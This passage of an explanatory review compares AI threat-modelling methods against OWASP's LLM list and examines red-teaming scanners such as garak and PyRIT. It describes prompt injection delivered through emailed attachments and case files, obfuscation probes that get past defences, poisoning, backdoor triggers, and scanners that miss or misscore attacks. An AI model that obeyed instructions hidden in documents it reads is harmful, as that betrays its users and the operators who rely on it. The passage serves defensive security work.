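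The product belongs to a small or medium-sized company. It reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports for them. Its diagram has 10 processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two external entities. The paper says that three of the processes use a language model, but it analyses four. The researchers applied each method to those four and compared the threats it found with OWASP's 2025 list:

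| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded Consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply Chain | No | No | No |
| Improper Output Handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive Agency | No | No | No |
| System Prompt Leakage | No | No | No |
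| Misinformation | No | No | No |

The tenth category, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, did not apply to this product. Of the other nine, the STRIDE-based framework covered three and the other methods covered four. The framework missed prompt injection, even though the product reads incoming email. It adds several attacks on machine learning to STRIDE, but these come from older research on adversarial machine learning, so a team can use an "AI-aware" method and still miss the threat at the top of OWASP's list.

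The study, like ATLAS, uses "poisoning" to mean more than tampering with training data. All three methods flagged customers' email attachments as a possible route for poisoned data, but the company buys access to a model and doesn't train any itself. For this product, the main danger from a malicious attachment is prompt injection.

The company depends on an outside supplier for its model, yet none of the methods gave it a way to show third-party machine learning libraries in a diagram or consider their risks. The methods also neglected the people around the system, although a wrong market report does more damage if nobody checks it before it reaches the customer. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want future diagrams to show where a faulty output could spread and who is responsible for checking it.

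Coverage is a rough measure because it shows whether a method names a category but not whether the threats are serious or the team could fix them. ThreatFinderAI also had an advantage, since it takes its threats from one OWASP project and the researchers scored it against another.

### What seven developers thought

Seven members of the company's development team rated the methods after reading a report on the researchers' results, without applying the methods themselves. They scored each method on seven aspects, using a six-point scale of agreement. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average on every aspect and did especially well on finding AI threats and on the effort of regular use. All three methods scored lowest on threats involving people. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point out that this matches the coverage results, but the developers had read those results before giving their scores.

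The developers named prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable threats to consider. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have caught leaks through cloud services on its own. This is good evidence that the exercise taught at least one developer something new.

The scores are harder to interpret because developers rated the AI-as-a-Service framework above ADMIn for revealing threats they would have missed, even though ADMIn includes prompt injection and the framework doesn't. The paper attributes this to ADMIn's less detailed descriptions of threats and to the fact that much of ADMIn concerns building models, which this company doesn't do. If so, the scores partly reflect how well each method suited the company and how fully it described the threats.

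The developers wanted any method they adopted to add threats to the ticketing system they already use to assign work, with a clear owner for each threat. They also asked for templates, such as checklists, and short training sessions.

The study covered only one product, so it shows that these methods can miss whole categories of threat, but not how often they do so or which method would work best elsewhere. The seven effort scores are predictions by people who had not yet drawn a diagram, and the study did not check whether the company later adopted a method or fixed anything.

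### How well does ThreatFinderAI work?

The tool's designers, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, divide the work into seven steps:

1. The user states what the system is for and what most needs protection, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
2. The user draws the system, with 72 symbols available for AI-related parts.
3. The tool extracts a list of assets from the drawing.
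4. It looks up threats to those assets in ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange and a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
5. The user decides which threats are relevant.
6. The tool suggests defences.
7. If the team wants a financial estimate, the user guesses how often each loss might happen and how much it would cost, and the tool simulates the total.

The tool can only look up what the user draws, so its designers advise users to include the collection of training data even if another company trained the model. If they leave that step out, the diagram has nowhere to show a poisoned pretraining set.

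In the main test, four experts in security and data science first examined a healthcare platform by hand and found 44 threats. Seven people without cybersecurity knowledge then watched a tutorial and examined the same platform with ThreatFinderAI. The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats. One of the four was a pharmacist who had struggled to identify the assets. The participants' usability scores ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100 and averaged about 62.

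A user could find all 44 of the threats that the experts found by accepting the tool's whole collection of 96, but only about 46% of the accepted threats would then be on the experts' list. The paper says that users still had to discard less relevant threats, but it doesn't report how many they wrongly kept. The test also had no comparison group working without the tool. It shows that ThreatFinderAI can give beginners the threats that experts found, but not that beginners can tell which ones matter.

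A second test involved a law firm that was considering a language model for drafting objection letters. The team's main goal was to keep customer data confidential, and it filtered the suggestions by that goal. Three threats remained: leaks through the prompt, sensitive data in the output, and theft from the customer database. The team had set the case files aside because they came from a third party. That is a good reason to examine them for prompt injection, since a document in a case file could contain instructions for the model. With the files excluded, the catalogue couldn't help the team find such an attack.

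The law firm's cost estimates also look doubtful. The team expected to lose customers between zero and five times in ten years, at 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. The simulation gave a middle estimate of 1.8 million francs, but even five losses at the midpoint of that range, 300,000 francs, would total only 1.5 million. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Automatic lookup does make it easier to keep an analysis up to date. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) proposes another method, which stores the description of a system separately from the collection of attacks and uses a program to match the two. A team could then rerun the match whenever someone adds an attack, without starting its analysis over.

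### Why passing the tests is weak evidence

Automated tools can attack a finished system with far more prompts than a person would type. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) describe *garak*, a free tool from NVIDIA with four main components. Generators connect it to the system under test, probes send attack prompts, buffs alter those prompts (for example by paraphrasing them), and detectors check the answers for signs that an attack worked.

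Each probe has tags linking it to catalogue entries. AVID's *garak* gives the example of a probe that tries to make a model reproduce the EICAR file, a harmless file for testing antivirus programs. The probe's tags put it under both "Information Leak" and "Adversarial Example" in AVID's taxonomy. A garak report can group results by AVID's categories or by the OWASP Top 10, and the choice affects which problems look worst.

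PyRIT, Microsoft's tool, is organised differently. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes using the tool to test the Phi-3 models on 15 categories of harm, such as hate speech and phishing, and describes no mapping to ATLAS or OWASP. Microsoft's *User Guide* still refers to standard tests across harm categories. But PyRIT can deliver an attack by email or through a web page, so it can test the route an outsider would use against the email assistant.

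A tag identifies the category of attack a test belongs to, but not how much of that category the test covers. *Prompt Injection (OWASP LLM 01)*, from another toolmaker, Giskard, includes a probe that scrambles words and changes capital letters until a prompt gets past the defences. An assistant could resist this probe in the chat window and still obey a plainly worded instruction in an email. A report on this probe alone would show no failures under LLM01 despite that weakness.

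The tools also score some attacks incorrectly. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran garak, PyRIT and two other tools against four language models and checked more than a thousand answers by hand. In the worst case, garak had a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. These were 2024 versions, so current ones may do better. In one conversation printed in the PyRIT paper, PyRIT counted a failed attack as successful when the model answered "COLOLOCO" and the password was COCOLOCO.

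Chance is another problem. A demonstration setup in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* asks for seven answers to each prompt. If an attack works 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that all seven fail is:

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

The test would therefore miss this attack almost half the time. A hundred failed attempts in a row would be better evidence, but the attack's true success rate could still be about 3%, which is enough for an attacker who can send many emails.

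Repeating garak's tests doesn't reveal attacks that nobody has added to the tool. Derczynski and colleagues call the vulnerabilities of language models an open class, because nobody can list them all even for one model. They also warn against using garak's results as a benchmark, and say that the tool does not test the wider system for problems such as weak access controls. A developer therefore wouldn't learn from it that the email assistant has a sending tool it doesn't need. A pass is even weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor, because the test would have to include the secret trigger to find one.

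A confirmed failure is much more informative than a pass, because one working attack proves the system is vulnerable. The tools are therefore useful for finding problems and checking that an old one hasn't returned after a model update. Microsoft itself says PyRIT is not a "replacement" for manual red teaming, according to ITPro's *Microsoft wants customers to start red teaming generative AI systems*.

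### Does a checklist spread expertise or narrow attention?

Supporters of checklists argue that these tools let ordinary developers use what specialists know. The best evidence comes from conventional security. De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues studied air traffic management professionals in *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls* (2015). People without security expertise who used a catalogue identified threats and defences of about the same quality as security experts did without one.

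This is encouraging, but the comparison included no non-experts working without a catalogue, so it is unclear how much the catalogue contributed. The participants' knowledge of air traffic may partly explain the result. Later experiments with 18 master's students and 15 air-traffic professionals partly supported the expected benefits for novices but not those for domain experts.

A catalogue's length also affects how easy it is to use. The non-experts in the study by De Gramatica and colleagues worried about finding their way around a catalogue, especially a large and general one. A developer can read OWASP's ten entries in an afternoon but would need much longer for the roughly 170 in ATLAS, although the shorter list leaves more out.

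Critics worry that a team will stop thinking when it reaches the end of the list. The company study shows that such a team could, for example, overlook its dependence on an outside model or fail to ask who checks the reports. A team that uses only AI catalogues could also miss ordinary flaws. Foundjem and colleagues found that the most common vulnerabilities in machine learning code repositories included buffer overflows and poor input checking, which are old problems in conventional software.

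These examples show that lists are incomplete. None of the AI studies here compared people with and without a list, so we can't tell from them whether using one makes people overlook threats they would otherwise have found. People also miss threats without an AI catalogue. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysts using STRIDE on ordinary software often missed threats.

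The case for checklists is therefore stronger than the case against them, at least for teams with little security experience. The risk that a list will narrow a team's attention is mainly a reason to choose carefully when to use it. Security experts in the air-traffic study valued a catalogue mostly for its common terminology and as a check that they had forgotten nothing. An experienced team can use a catalogue the same way, by discussing its own diagram first and opening the catalogue afterwards. A team of beginners may need the catalogue from the start, because its members can't discuss attacks none of them has heard of.
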